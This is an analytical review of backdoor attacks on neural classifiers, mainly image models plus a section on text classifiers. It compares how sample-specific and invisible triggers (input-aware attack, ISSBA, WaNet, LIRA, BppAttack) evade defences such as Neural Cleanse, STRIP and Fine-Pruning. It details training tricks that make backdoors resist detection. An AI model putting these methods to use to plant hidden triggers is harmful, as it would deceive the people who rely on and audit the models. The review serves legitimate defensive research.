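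A large pasted area can cause errors just by covering the object, so SentiNet also fills the same area with noise as a control and measures the network's confidence. A trigger should change many labels when pasted, but the noise should have little effect. In tests on poisoned networks, Trojan models and adversarial patches, SentiNet detected 96.2% of attacks on average and correctly accepted 95.4% of clean images.

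SentiNet looks for an influential area in a single image, not one common to many images as Li and colleagues describe, so finding the area does not require a shared trigger. The next test, which pastes that area onto other images, does require one, so a trigger that works on only one image defeats SentiNet there. SentiNet also needs the trigger to be confined to a small part of the image, whether or not the trigger varies. Gao and colleagues say that large triggers such as the Hello Kitty picture can evade it even though they are fixed.

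*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, and stops when accuracy on those images falls too far. The method never searches for a trigger or compares two images. It requires only that the backdoor use neurons that clean images leave mostly inactive.

Li and colleagues argue that this separation probably exists because a fixed trigger is simple enough for a few independent neurons to recognise. Sample-specific triggers are more complicated, so the network may have to recognise them with neurons it also uses for ordinary images. This explanation is plausible but is a guess about what training tends to produce. Nguyen and Tran disagree, and do not count Fine-Pruning among the defences that assume a fixed trigger.

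They seem to be right, because Liu and colleagues broke the separation with fixed triggers. Their attacker first removes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the inactive neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes this model removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. Whether pruning works therefore depends on where in the network the backdoor ends up, not on whether the trigger is fixed.

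### The same argument for text

Backdoors in text classifiers raise a similar problem. If the trigger is a fixed word or phrase, as in a simple attack, a defender can search for words that change the label of many sentences. Dynamic attacks instead use a feature such as writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, so the wording varies between sentences. Hidden Killer, for example, rephrases sentences to follow a structure that is rare in the training data. Many of the rephrased sentences begin with phrases like "when you" or "if you", which inversion might recover.

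Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, tested these phrases on ten backdoored models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. "When you" was the most common, appearing in 32% of the poisoned sentences, but adding it to clean sentences activated the backdoor only 41% of the time. None of the 12 most common phrases activated it more than half the time, though "when you" and "if you" together did so 63% of the time.

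A defender usually runs inversion on a small sample, however, and a phrase might happen to work on most of the sentences in it. Zeng and colleagues calculated how likely this is. Suppose a phrase works on a share α of N available sentences. The defender draws n of them at random and reports a backdoor if the phrase works on at least a share β of the sample. The probability of a report is

p = Σ C(αN, k) · C(N − αN, n − k) / C(N, n)

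where the sum runs over every whole number k from βn to n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that the phrase works on exactly k of the sentences drawn. With N = 400, α = 0.6 and n = 20, the phrase works on 240 of the 400 sentences. If the defender requires it to work on 18 of the 20 drawn, p is 0.003. If 16 are enough, p is 0.047.

This obstacle is weaker than the one claimed for images, because the phrase works on many sentences and the defender only needs to draw a suitable sample. At p = 0.047, a defender who drew 50 separate samples would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one. However, clean models would also have 50 chances to produce a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the search finds the right phrase, but Zeng and colleagues report that PICCOLO, an inversion method for text, often returned other words. In attacks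 based on writing style, the poisoned sentences have no common phrase to find.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless detected these backdoors without searching for words. They slightly altered the model's weights until the model gave a few ordinary texts the suspected target label, then checked whether the same alteration changed the labels of other texts. In a backdoored model, the alteration tended to do so because it activated the neurons that the trigger would normally activate. The average AUC was above 0.95. The reuse test therefore still worked when applied to a change in the weights instead of a change in the input.

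### Where the argument is weakest

The argument assumes that the triggers are non-reusable, which has to be measured in the trained model. Li and colleagues' definition of a sample-specific attack requires only that different images contain different triggers, so one image's trigger may still work on another. Even if an attacker shows that mismatched triggers fail, other small patterns may work. The defender can look for a pattern that the generator would never produce, and the model may respond to it because it resembles many triggers at once. Huster and Ekwedike's inverted pixels show that a fixed pattern can exploit a backdoor even if the attacker never used a fixed pattern.

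The argument also assumes that the defender has to search for a pattern of pixels, but a defender could instead search for the trigger function, or for features that the triggers share inside the network. A sample-specific backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it works on images that were not in the training set, so the network must have learned some general way to recognise new triggers, which these searches might find.

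## The input-aware attack and its test of non-reusable triggers

Nguyen and Tran designed their input-aware attack to make triggers non-reusable. They also trained versions that omitted parts of the training objective, which helps separate the effect of varied triggers from that of non-reusable ones.

### Two conditions on the triggers

The attack uses a trigger generator g, a network that takes an image and returns a pattern. A second generator produces the mask, so the trigger can also cover different pixels in different images. B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ)) denotes image xᵢ carrying the trigger made from image xⱼ, combined by the usual patch formula. Nguyen and Tran call the attack strictly input-aware if it meets two conditions.

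Diversity: for some ε > 0, ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε for all i ≠ j

Non-reusability: f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ for all i ≠ j

The double bars measure distance, f is the classifier and yᵢ is the true label of xᵢ. The diversity condition requires two patterns to differ by at least a fixed proportion of the difference between their images. The non-reusability condition requires the classifier to still give an image its true label when it carries another image's trigger.

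The diversity condition is weak. On a finite set of images, any generator that never repeats a pattern exactly satisfies it, because ε can be as small as necessary. The patterns could be identical except for a few faint pixels. Non-reusability is much more demanding, and no real classifier meets it exactly, since none labels every image correctly even without a trigger. Nguyen and Tran therefore train towards both conditions and measure how close the classifier comes to non-reusability.

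### Training in three modes

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. Each training image goes through one of three modes, chosen at random.

| Mode | Share of images | What the classifier receives | Label it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | xᵢ | true label yᵢ |
| Attack | 10% | xᵢ with its own trigger g(xᵢ) | target label |
| Cross-trigger | 10% | xᵢ with another image's trigger g(xⱼ) | true label yᵢ |

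BadNets uses only the clean and attack modes, without the cross-trigger mode. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and there are two pictures, one of a cat and one of a ship, each with its own trigger. The classifier should label both pictures "airplane". In the cross-trigger mode, the triggers are swapped, and it should label the pictures "cat" and "ship". The classifier cannot learn this by recognising triggers alone, because each trigger leads to "airplane" on one picture but not on the other.

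The classifier has to learn whether a picture and a trigger belong together, because scoring them separately and adding the scores wouldn't work either. The two matched combinations contain the same pictures and triggers as the two mismatched ones, so their scores would have the same total. If both matched combinations passed the threshold for "airplane", at least one mismatched combination would have to pass it too.

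The diversity loss keeps the generator from producing the same pattern for every image:

diversity loss = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖

This loss is the inverse of the ratio in the diversity condition. For two images a distance of 10 apart, patterns 5 apart give a loss of 2, while patterns 0.1 apart give a loss of 100. The attacker weights this loss and adds it to the classification errors from the three modes.

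### How often a trigger still transfers

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The generator made new triggers from the test images, so the classifier could not succeed by matching trigger patterns from training. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when they carry another image's trigger.

| Dataset | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
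|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabeled 11.84% of images with a mismatched trigger and 5.35% of clean images, so the mismatched trigger added about 6.5 percentage points of error. The increases were about 4.3 points on MNIST and 2.5 on GTSRB. Some of these extra errors may not mean that the trigger transferred, since a visible pattern can cause a label other than the target without activating the backdoor. The triggers are "non-reusable" in the sense that most of them fail on most other images, with some exceptions.

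Cross-trigger accuracy is an average, so it also does not show how the exceptions are distributed. If each trigger worked on 6% of other images, none would be much use to a defender. If 6% of the triggers worked on every image, the average would be the same, but each of those triggers would be as useful for inversion as a fixed patch. The attack therefore still has to be tested against an actual search.

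The attacker has some control over how reusable the triggers are. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of CIFAR-10 training images in the cross-trigger mode from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy rose from about 80% to 93%. They were surprised that raising the share in the attack mode also increased cross-trigger accuracy.

Nguyen and Tran also trained an all-to-all version, in which the attacker's target label depends on the image's true class. On CIFAR-10, they report a benign accuracy of 94.49%, an attack success rate of 93.16% and a cross-trigger accuracy of 89.40%. The lower success rate is understandable, because the network now has to recognise the object before it can give the corresponding wrong label.

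### Tests against defences

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets, with anomaly indices below its threshold of 2. Nguyen and Tran say this happened because no small pattern works on every image.

They also tried two methods of removal. In the Fine-Pruning test, they removed neurons that were inactive on clean images and tracked benign accuracy and attack success rate as they removed more. Benign accuracy was never substantially higher than the attack success rate, so pruning enough to disable the trigger would also have ruined the classifier. One plausible reason is that the classifier needs its ordinary image-recognition neurons to check whether a trigger matches the picture. However, the test covered only pruning, whereas the full Fine-Pruning method also retrains the pruned network on clean images.

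Mode Connectivity, the other removal method, starts with two tampered models. The defender uses a small set of clean images to find a curve of models between them, along which the weights change gradually from one model's to the other's. The defender hopes that a model partway along the curve will still classify clean images well but no longer respond to the trigger. Such a model would have low error on clean images and high error on triggered images, measured against the target label.

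On CIFAR-10, the two error rates stayed close together. The largest gap, 20 percentage points, occurred halfway along the curve with 2,500 clean images, the most tested. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the method cannot mitigate their backdoor. This conclusion is fair for the amounts of data they tried, but a defender with more clean images might do better.

STRIP failed too. After blending, the entropies for triggered images fell in much the same range as those of a clean model.

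Nguyen and Tran then tested whether simple image processing would break the match between image and trigger. They smoothed the CIFAR-10 images by averaging over small squares of pixels, or stored each colour value in fewer bits.

| Processing | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% |
| Smoothing, 3 × 3 | 69.30% | 99.61% |
| Smoothing, 5 × 5 | 35.24% | 99.67% |
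| Colour reduced to 3 bits | 85.81% | 98.76% |
| Colour reduced to 1 bit | 22.87% | 89.94% |

The trigger survives heavy smoothing, which blurs the picture and its trigger together, so the match between them apparently does not depend on fine detail. It does not survive blending, which introduces content from a different picture.

The attack success rates in this table are probably somewhat inflated, though. A classifier that gets 65% of smoothed clean images wrong may be labelling many of them as airplanes even without a trigger, and those images would count as successful attacks once the trigger was added. Defaulting to one label raises the success rate much less in the all-to-all version, where Nguyen and Tran found that attack success fell together with benign accuracy. That fall would also be expected if the network could no longer recognise the objects. Either way, smoothing is a poor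 defence, because it damages the classifier at least as quickly as it damages the attack.

Finally, Nguyen and Tran made Grad-CAM heatmaps for predictions on traffic signs. For BadNets and two newer attacks, the heatmaps highlighted the trigger. For the input-aware attack, the highlighted area spread across the image. They attribute this to the requirement that the trigger match the image, which makes the image's content as important as the trigger. SentiNet would have trouble with this attack even before the step that reuses the extracted region on other images, because it needs the heatmap to isolate a small area.

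### Training without the cross-trigger mode

The attack differs from BadNets in several ways, so these results alone cannot establish which difference defeated Neural Cleanse. Nguyen and Tran partly separated their effects by training the CIFAR-10 model again without the cross-trigger mode, without the diversity loss, and without either.

| | With the cross-trigger mode | Without the cross-trigger mode |
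|---|---|---|
| With the diversity loss | Cross-trigger accuracy 88.16%; anomaly index below 2 | Cross-trigger accuracy about 10%; anomaly index 9.43 |
| Without the diversity loss | Training fails; all three accuracies about 10% | One pattern for every image; behaves like BadNets |

Without the cross-trigger mode, the model did as well as before on clean images and on images with their own triggers, but its cross-trigger accuracy was about 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that labeled every image "airplane" would get the same score. Nearly every trigger must therefore have worked on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse detected this model easily.

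The version without the cross-trigger mode kept the diversity loss, which strongly pushed the generator to make a different pattern for each image. Neural Cleanse still detected it, presumably because any one of its many triggers would work as the universal pattern that Neural Cleanse looks for. This version and the full attack used the same dataset and the same kind of classifier, and the attacker controlled the training in both. The cross-trigger mode changed whether the classifier responded to a trigger on the wrong image. This is good evidence that non-reusability, rather than varied appearance, protected the full attack from inversion.

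Varied patterns are still necessary, because a trigger that is the same on every image can be reused. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for all images, so the attack mode required the target label and the cross-trigger mode required the true label for identical inputs. Nguyen and Tran give this contradiction as the reason training failed. It explains the attack and cross-trigger results better than it explains the benign accuracy of 10%, since four-fifths of the training images had no trigger and carried consistent labels. The diversity loss seems to matter mainly because it makes non-reusable triggers possible.

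This evidence is incomplete because Nguyen and Tran do not show how varied the patterns were without the cross-trigger mode. The diversity loss penalises patterns that are close together, but the patterns could still all share a feature, and the generator may have learned to produce one when reuse was not penalised. The patterns would then have become less varied as well as more reusable. Measuring the distances between them, or looking for a shared feature, would help to settle this.

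The comparison also covers only two cases, one where triggers nearly always transfer between images and one where they rarely do. Nguyen and Tran produced intermediate models by changing the share of cross-trigger images, but they give no anomaly indices for those models. It is therefore unclear how reusable triggers can be before inversion succeeds.

"Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack" reports only the Neural Cleanse result for the version without the cross-trigger mode, not whether Fine-Pruning or Mode Connectivity would have repaired it. The full attack resisted both, but a model with reusable triggers might have resisted them too. The evidence that non-reusability causes resistance therefore covers inversion but not removal.

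### Varied triggers that work on any image

Other attackers have deliberately used triggers that vary but can be reused. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) describe three such attacks in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In the simplest, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills a small patch with random values and puts it at a random position from a chosen set. The attacker wants the model to return the target label for any such patch, at any of those positions, on any image. The second attack trains a generator jointly with the classifier to turn random noise into patches. The third also gives the generator the desired target label, so it can make different patches for different labels.

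None of these generators takes the clean image as input, so the triggers vary but are not sample-specific in the sense used here, and they are reusable by design. Salem and colleagues still report that their three attacks bypass Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP, with an attack success rate of almost 100%, which suggests that non-reusability is not the only way to escape inversion. On CIFAR-10, benign accuracy was about 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

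This is hard to reconcile with the anomaly index of 9.43, but differences between the attacks might explain it. Salem and colleagues' attack can plant backdoors for every label at once, and Wang and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse's outlier test fails when many labels are infected. Varying the patch's location could also make the search for a trigger harder. Salem and colleagues add that an attacker can include a term in the generator's objective to evade a particular defence, which could help against STRIP whether or not the triggers are reusable. Their results suggest that non-reusability may not be the only way to evade Neural Cleanse, but they do not undermine the finding that it made the difference in the input-aware attack.

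Some of the same triggers were easier to find with Grad-CAM heatmaps. In Nguyen and Tran's test, Grad-CAM located the patches used in one of the newer attacks, by Salem and colleagues. Those patches work on any picture, so the network can respond to the patch and ignore the rest of the image.

Reusability also matters if a defender captures a triggered image. Salem and colleagues note that a defender who obtains a single image with a fixed trigger can cut the trigger out, add it to correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it. This repair requires no inversion, but it should achieve little against a non-reusable trigger, because the model already gives most other images their true labels when they carry the captured pattern. To get useful training examples, the defender would have to capture many triggered images or the generator itself. Nguyen and Tran did not test whether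 non-reusability hinders this kind of removal.

### Limits of the tests

The attack requires control of training, whereas poisoning the data is enough for Random Backdoor, whose patches are independent of the model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks*, argue that an attacker could realistically control the training of networks that run partly on quantum hardware, because the hardware is expensive and users often pay an outside provider to do the training. Their attack keeps the clean, attack and cross-trigger modes but adds a loss based on the quantum state before measurement, because measurement discards information that could help train the generator. They report that the attack resists visual inspection, fine-tuning and a method that looks for unusual directions in feature space. None of these defences reconstructs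 a trigger, so the results extend the attack to a new kind of network but don't add to the evidence on inversion.

Nguyen and Tran's triggers are also easy to see. They describe the patterns as unnatural and hope to make them less noticeable. Visibility doesn't affect whether Neural Cleanse can reconstruct a trigger from the model, but a person looking at the incoming images might stop the attack without any such method. One reviewer of the paper called the triggers "very visible" and doubted that the attack had much practical value, because it requires so much control and adversarial examples can also change a label. Another reviewer was satisfied by the additional experiments, which included the Mode Connectivity test.

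The images were small, at 28 × 28 pixels for the digits and 32 × 32 for the objects and signs. On larger images, the generator has more room to vary its patterns, but the classifier must also compare a trigger with much more content. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

The defences all date from 2020 or earlier, and most were designed with fixed triggers in mind. Researchers could test later defences on the attack, and *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) tests its repair method on both the single-target and all-to-all versions.

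## Invisible triggers that vary with the image

The input-aware attack's triggers are easy to see, and the attacker has to run the training. Li and colleagues designed their hidden-message attack, which other researchers call ISSBA or SSBA, to avoid both drawbacks. It adds faint noise that differs from image to image, and the attacker only has to poison the training data. WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack, which appeared at about the same time, also make small changes across the whole image, but their attackers control the training.

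### A hidden message in each image

ISSBA is based on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. Li and colleagues train two networks together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a short string and returns a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. The decoder learns to recover the string. The training objective penalises both visible differences between the two images and errors in the decoded string. The string can be the target label's name or number, or even a random character.

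After this training, the attacker no longer needs the decoder. The attacker runs some of the training images through the encoder with the chosen string, changes their labels to the target label, and passes the data to the victim, who trains a classifier in the usual way. The classifier learns to connect the hidden string with the target label, much as a BadNets classifier does with the patch. To attack the finished model, the attacker runs a new image through the encoder, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

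In Li and colleagues' definition, an attack with trigger function G is sample-specific if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for all images xᵢ ≠ xⱼ

Here T(G(x)) is the trigger in the triggered image G(x). Like the diversity condition of the input-aware attack, the definition is met even when triggers differ only slightly, and it does not require that a trigger made for one image fail on others.

The definition also depends on what counts as the trigger. Li and colleagues mean the noise, which varies between images but carries the same message in all of them. If T returned the decoded message instead, ISSBA would be a fixed-trigger attack. The noise is more relevant to a defender who searches for a pattern of pixels, but the message may be closer to what the classifier has learned, and so more relevant to a defender who examines the network's inner layers.

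### Success without a defence

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, and on photographs of the 100 people who appear most often in MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity face dataset. All images were 224 × 224 pixels, much larger than those in the input-aware experiments. The classifier was ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and the poisoning rate was 10%.

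| | ImageNet: benign accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | Faces: benign accuracy | Faces: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended attack | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

ISSBA was about as effective as BadNets, and poisoning 2% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different dataset. One that Li and colleagues trained on faces produced triggers that worked 99.4% of the time in an ImageNet classifier.

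"Invisible" is relative here. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest pixel change from the sample-specific triggers was about 83 on ImageNet and 91 on faces, compared with about 23 for the blended attack and more than 229 for BadNets. Li and colleagues still consider the images natural-looking.

### The original defence tests

In these experiments, the BadNets trigger was a 20 × 20 white square with a cross-line, in the bottom right corner, covering 0.8% of the image. The blended attack used the same square at 10% opacity rather than a faint picture spread over the whole image. ISSBA changes the entire image, so any difference in how the fixed triggers and ISSBA fared against a defence could come from the size of the trigger as easily as from whether it varies between images.

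Neural Cleanse recovered patterns resembling the white square for both fixed triggers. ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than either, and Li and colleagues describe the patterns recovered for it as meaningless.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. ISSBA again had the lowest anomaly index of the three attacks on ImageNet, but it had the highest on faces. They still count this as resistance, arguing that Neural Cleanse succeeds only if the pattern it selects is also close to the real trigger, and the pattern again looked meaningless.

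This overstates the attack's success. A high anomaly index is enough to warn the defender that the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse's experiments on BadNets also showed that a recovered pattern can be useful for repair without looking like the trigger. It needs to activate the backdoor through similar neurons. Faint noise would look meaningless to a person even if Neural Cleanse recovered it perfectly. Li and colleagues do not report whether the recovered pattern worked as a trigger on new images, or whether retraining with it would have repaired the model.

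Two defences that examine incoming images did worse against ISSBA than against the fixed triggers. STRIP, which blends other pictures into the image, measured higher prediction entropy for ISSBA. SentiNet relies on Grad-CAM heatmaps, which highlighted the square but not ISSBA's noise. A heatmap can hardly isolate a trigger that covers the whole picture, so this result is weak evidence that varying the trigger defeats SentiNet. Li and colleagues also tried a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern that pushes many images towards one label, and found that Grad-CAM identified it consistently. This would be a useful control for trigger size, but they do not specify how much of the image the perturbation covered.

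Spectral Signatures, another defence in the comparison, looks for poisoned images in the training data. It finds the direction in feature space along which the images vary most and treats those furthest along it as outliers. Li and colleagues scored 50 clean and 50 triggered images, and the clean ones received unexpectedly high scores. An even split is an odd test for an outlier method, because poisoned images are usually a small minority. Li and colleagues also tested the detector from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, which looks for a label whose score rises unusually far under a universal perturbation. The target label did not have the largest rise on either dataset, even after they tuned the detector's settings.

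Fine-Pruning is the only one of these tests that concerns removal. Li and colleagues pruned up to 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. BadNets' success rate fell sharply and the blended attack's dropped below 10%, but ISSBA's fell by less than 5 points and stayed above 95%. On ImageNet with VGG-16, it was still above 95% after they pruned 60% of the neurons. This is good evidence that ISSBA resists pruning better than a small square does. However, as in the input-aware experiments, the test did not include the retraining that normally follows pruning.

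### Moving a trigger to another image

Li and colleagues also checked whether the triggers were "exclusive", meaning non-reusable. They gave each test image the noise that the encoder had made for another randomly chosen image, instead of its own.

| | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with the image's own trigger | 99.5% | 100% |
| ASR with another image's trigger | 23.3% | 98.1% |

On ImageNet, triggers usually failed on other images, but the 23.3% success rate is still high for a classifier with 200 classes, and a model without a backdoor almost never gave triggered images the target label. Moving a trigger from one face to another made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that faces have similar features, which helps the trigger generalise. They did not test this, but it is plausible because they had aligned and cropped the faces so that eyes and mouths would appear in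 roughly the same places.

ISSBA's training does nothing to stop a trigger made for one image from working on another. The victim trains the classifier normally, and the data contain no correctly labeled images carrying another image's trigger. The input-aware attacker included such images to make the triggers non-reusable. In ISSBA, how reusable the triggers are depends on the data and the encoder, so reusability can be low on one dataset and almost complete on another.

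The face result weakens Li and colleagues' argument that ISSBA resists defences because the defender has no common trigger to find. If a randomly chosen trigger works on 98.1% of other faces on average, at least one trigger must work on about that share of them. That noise pattern is in effect a universal trigger, because a defender could add it to nearly any face and get the target label. When the classifier was ResNet-18, the face model resisted Neural Cleanse even though such patterns existed.

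One possible reason is that the patterns were too large. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask, and an exact mask would have size 400 for the BadNets square and only 40 for the blended one. If imitating ISSBA's noise took an average mask value of 0.1, the mask would have a size of about 5,000 over 224 × 224 pixels. A mask that large might not stand out from those of the other classes, even if the pattern worked on every face. Li and colleagues would have needed to run Neural Cleanse on a fixed noise pattern with the same strength and coverage to separate the two explanations.

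ISSBA had a higher anomaly index than either fixed trigger on faces with VGG-16, which complicates this account. Perhaps the search found a smaller pattern that exploited the reusable triggers. Li and colleagues ran the exclusiveness test on ResNet-18, so whether the triggers were equally reusable in VGG-16 is unknown.

Non-reusability also cannot explain why the face model resists pruning, but the complexity of the noise could, as Li and colleagues suggest. The same is true of the model's resistance to STRIP. Blending weakens the noise and mixes it with another picture's texture, so a trigger that works at full strength on almost any face might fail after blending. For ImageNet, non-reusability remains a reasonable explanation, though the size of the trigger would also explain the results.

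Li and colleagues also ran images of pure random noise through the encoder and fed them to both classifiers. The attack succeeded on 100% of them in the ImageNet model and 99.9% in the face model, so the classifiers did not need a recognisable picture to respond to the trigger. They seem to have learned a general property of the encoder's output. On ImageNet, the trigger noise made for one photograph often loses that property when added to another, but running the second photograph through the encoder restores it.

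### One warp for every image

Nguyen and Tran's earlier attack used visible patterns. Their *WaNet* (2021) instead shifts parts of an image by small distances, as if the picture were printed on slightly stretched rubber. The attacker chooses a small grid of random shifts, interpolates it smoothly across the whole image, and applies the resulting warping field to every image. These distortions are hard to notice. When 40 participants sorted genuine traffic signs from warped ones, they were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks.

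The warping field is fixed, but the pixel changes depend on the image. Shifting part of a plain blue sky changes almost nothing, while the same shift at the edge of a sign can turn white pixels red. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) differ from Wu and colleagues by listing WaNet only as invisible and reserving "sample-specific" for the input-aware attack, LIRA and ISSBA.

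Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9%. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all four datasets, and on the digits and CIFAR-10 the anomaly index was lower than for a clean model. Nguyen and Tran say this is because a warp works differently from a patch. No single mask and pattern can reproduce the warp on every image, because the colours it moves come from the image.

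When Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet on only clean and warped images, the attack worked equally well, but Neural Cleanse detected it. The pattern it recovered for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 was a few scattered points. The network had learned small pixel-level artefacts left by the warp rather than the warp itself, and a fixed pattern could imitate them.

To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added a "noise mode", in which the attacker warps some training images with randomly altered versions of the field and keeps their correct labels. The network then has to distinguish the attacker's warp from similar ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with other warps was 93.6%, close to the benign accuracy of 94.2%. With noise mode, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern about as large as the one it recovers from a clean model.

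WaNet's noise mode and the input-aware attack's cross-trigger mode both train the network to ignore triggers that are almost right. The cross-trigger mode applies one image's pattern to another image, while the noise mode changes the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran do not test what happens when the pixel changes from one warped image are added to another. The attacker's warp works on almost any image, so WaNet's trigger function is completely reusable, and the attack's resistance to Neural Cleanse cannot depend on giving each image its own warp.

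WaNet also withstood the other defenses Nguyen and Tran tested. Pruning never left benign accuracy much above the attack success rate, STRIP's entropies looked normal, and Spectral Signatures could not separate warped from clean images. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

### Learned noise and rounded colours

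In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) use a neural network to generate the trigger. Their trigger function is T(x) = x + g(x), where the generator g produces faint noise for each image, with a fixed limit on how much it can change any pixel. The attacker first trains the generator and the classifier in alternation. The generator learns to produce noise that makes the current classifier output the target label, and the classifier learns to give images with that noise the target label while still labelling clean images correctly. The attacker then freezes the generator and trains only the classifier further. The changes are so small that Doan and colleagues amplify them 500 times to make them visible in an illustration.

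The objective allows the noise to vary between images but does not require this. It has nothing like the input-aware attack's diversity loss, so a generator that added the same faint pattern to every image could satisfy it. It also has no term that penalises a trigger for working on images it was not generated for. Doan and colleagues say the learned triggers differ between images, and they expect this to make the backdoor very difficult to detect. They report a 100% success rate on several datasets and say the attack bypasses existing defences.

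BppAttack needs no generator. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use a fixed rule that reduces the number of colours in an image. If each colour channel has values from 0 to 255, the rule for a reduction to d bits is

T(x) = 255 · round(x · (2ᵈ − 1) / 255) / (2ᵈ − 1)

By default d is 5, which leaves 32 levels about 8 apart. A pixel value of 100 becomes roughly 99, while 103 becomes roughly 107. The rule is the same everywhere, but it darkens one pixel and brightens another that was almost identical. Wang, Zhai and Ma then use dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide any visible bands of colour. In a test like WaNet's, participants were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. (They compare this favourably with ISSBA, whose example image they describe as having an unnatural "black fog".)

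Wang, Zhai and Ma explicitly aim for non-reusable triggers. Writing R(x) = T(x) − x for the change the rule makes to an image, and η(y) for the attacker's label for an image of class y, they want the model M to satisfy

M(x + R(x)) = η(y) and M(x + R(x′)) = y for x′ ≠ x

Adding one image's rounding errors to another will not generally put the second image's colours on the 32 permitted levels, so a network that detected those levels would ignore the mismatched change. However, Wang, Zhai and Ma do not report testing this, so their network may have learned to detect something else.

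Neural Cleanse apparently detected the colour-rounding backdoor when the model was trained in the ordinary way, giving it an anomaly index above 2 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Zhai and Ma avoided detection by also training on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that push the network towards the target label. These served as negative examples, so that the network would learn to respond to the colour rounding and not to other small changes. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the resulting model. Because Neural Cleanse searches for small changes that lead to the target label, this training might hide a backdoor from it even if the trigger did not vary.

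BppAttack's results on removal are harder to interpret. Pruning did not remove the backdoor, although on CelebA it brought the attack success rate below the benign accuracy. Wang, Zhai and Ma also tried Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a model to match the inner activations of a copy fine-tuned on clean images. On traffic signs, this cut the attack success rate from 99.96% to 2.15%, but benign accuracy fell from 99.25% to 14.21%. They count this as resilience, and a defence that ruins the model has failed. However, they used the defence's default settings, and such a severe collapse suggests that those settings did not suit the model.

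Neural Cleanse also detected BppAttack, WaNet and the input-aware attack when the attacker trained the network without near misses, even though none of these attacks uses one constant pattern. All three evaded detection only with these extra training examples, and adding them requires control of the training. By contrast, ISSBA resisted Neural Cleanse after ordinary training in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but its experiments used much larger images, so the results are hard to compare directly.

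### STRIP on other networks

Liu, Li and colleagues later retested STRIP on ISSBA, WaNet, LIRA and several other attacks, but not on BppAttack. They measured how well it separated triggered from clean images, again as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are their results for the 200 ImageNet classes that Li and colleagues had used, with a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer type of network that compares patches of the image.

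| Attack | WideResNet (convolutional) | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.921 | 0.992 |
| Blended attack | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| ISSBA | 0.765 | 0.715 |
| LIRA | 0.693 | 0.993 |
| WaNet | 0.584 | 0.726 |
| Input-aware attack | 0.421 | 0.944 |

In the convolutional network, STRIP did well against both fixed triggers but did worse than guessing against the input-aware attack, as expected if blending breaks the match between a trigger and its image. Its result against ISSBA fell in between, so the claim that ISSBA evades STRIP is only partly right. STRIP's score against ISSBA also varied widely on other datasets, from 0.364 on CIFAR-10 to 0.808 on CIFAR-100.

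In the transformer, STRIP detected the input-aware attack and LIRA almost as well as it detected BadNets, or better. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that STRIP's performance depends partly on the choice of network. An attack that evades STRIP in one network may therefore not evade it in another, even though its trigger function works the same way. The transformer may have learned to recognise the triggers in a way that made them more reusable, but the STRIP scores alone cannot establish this.

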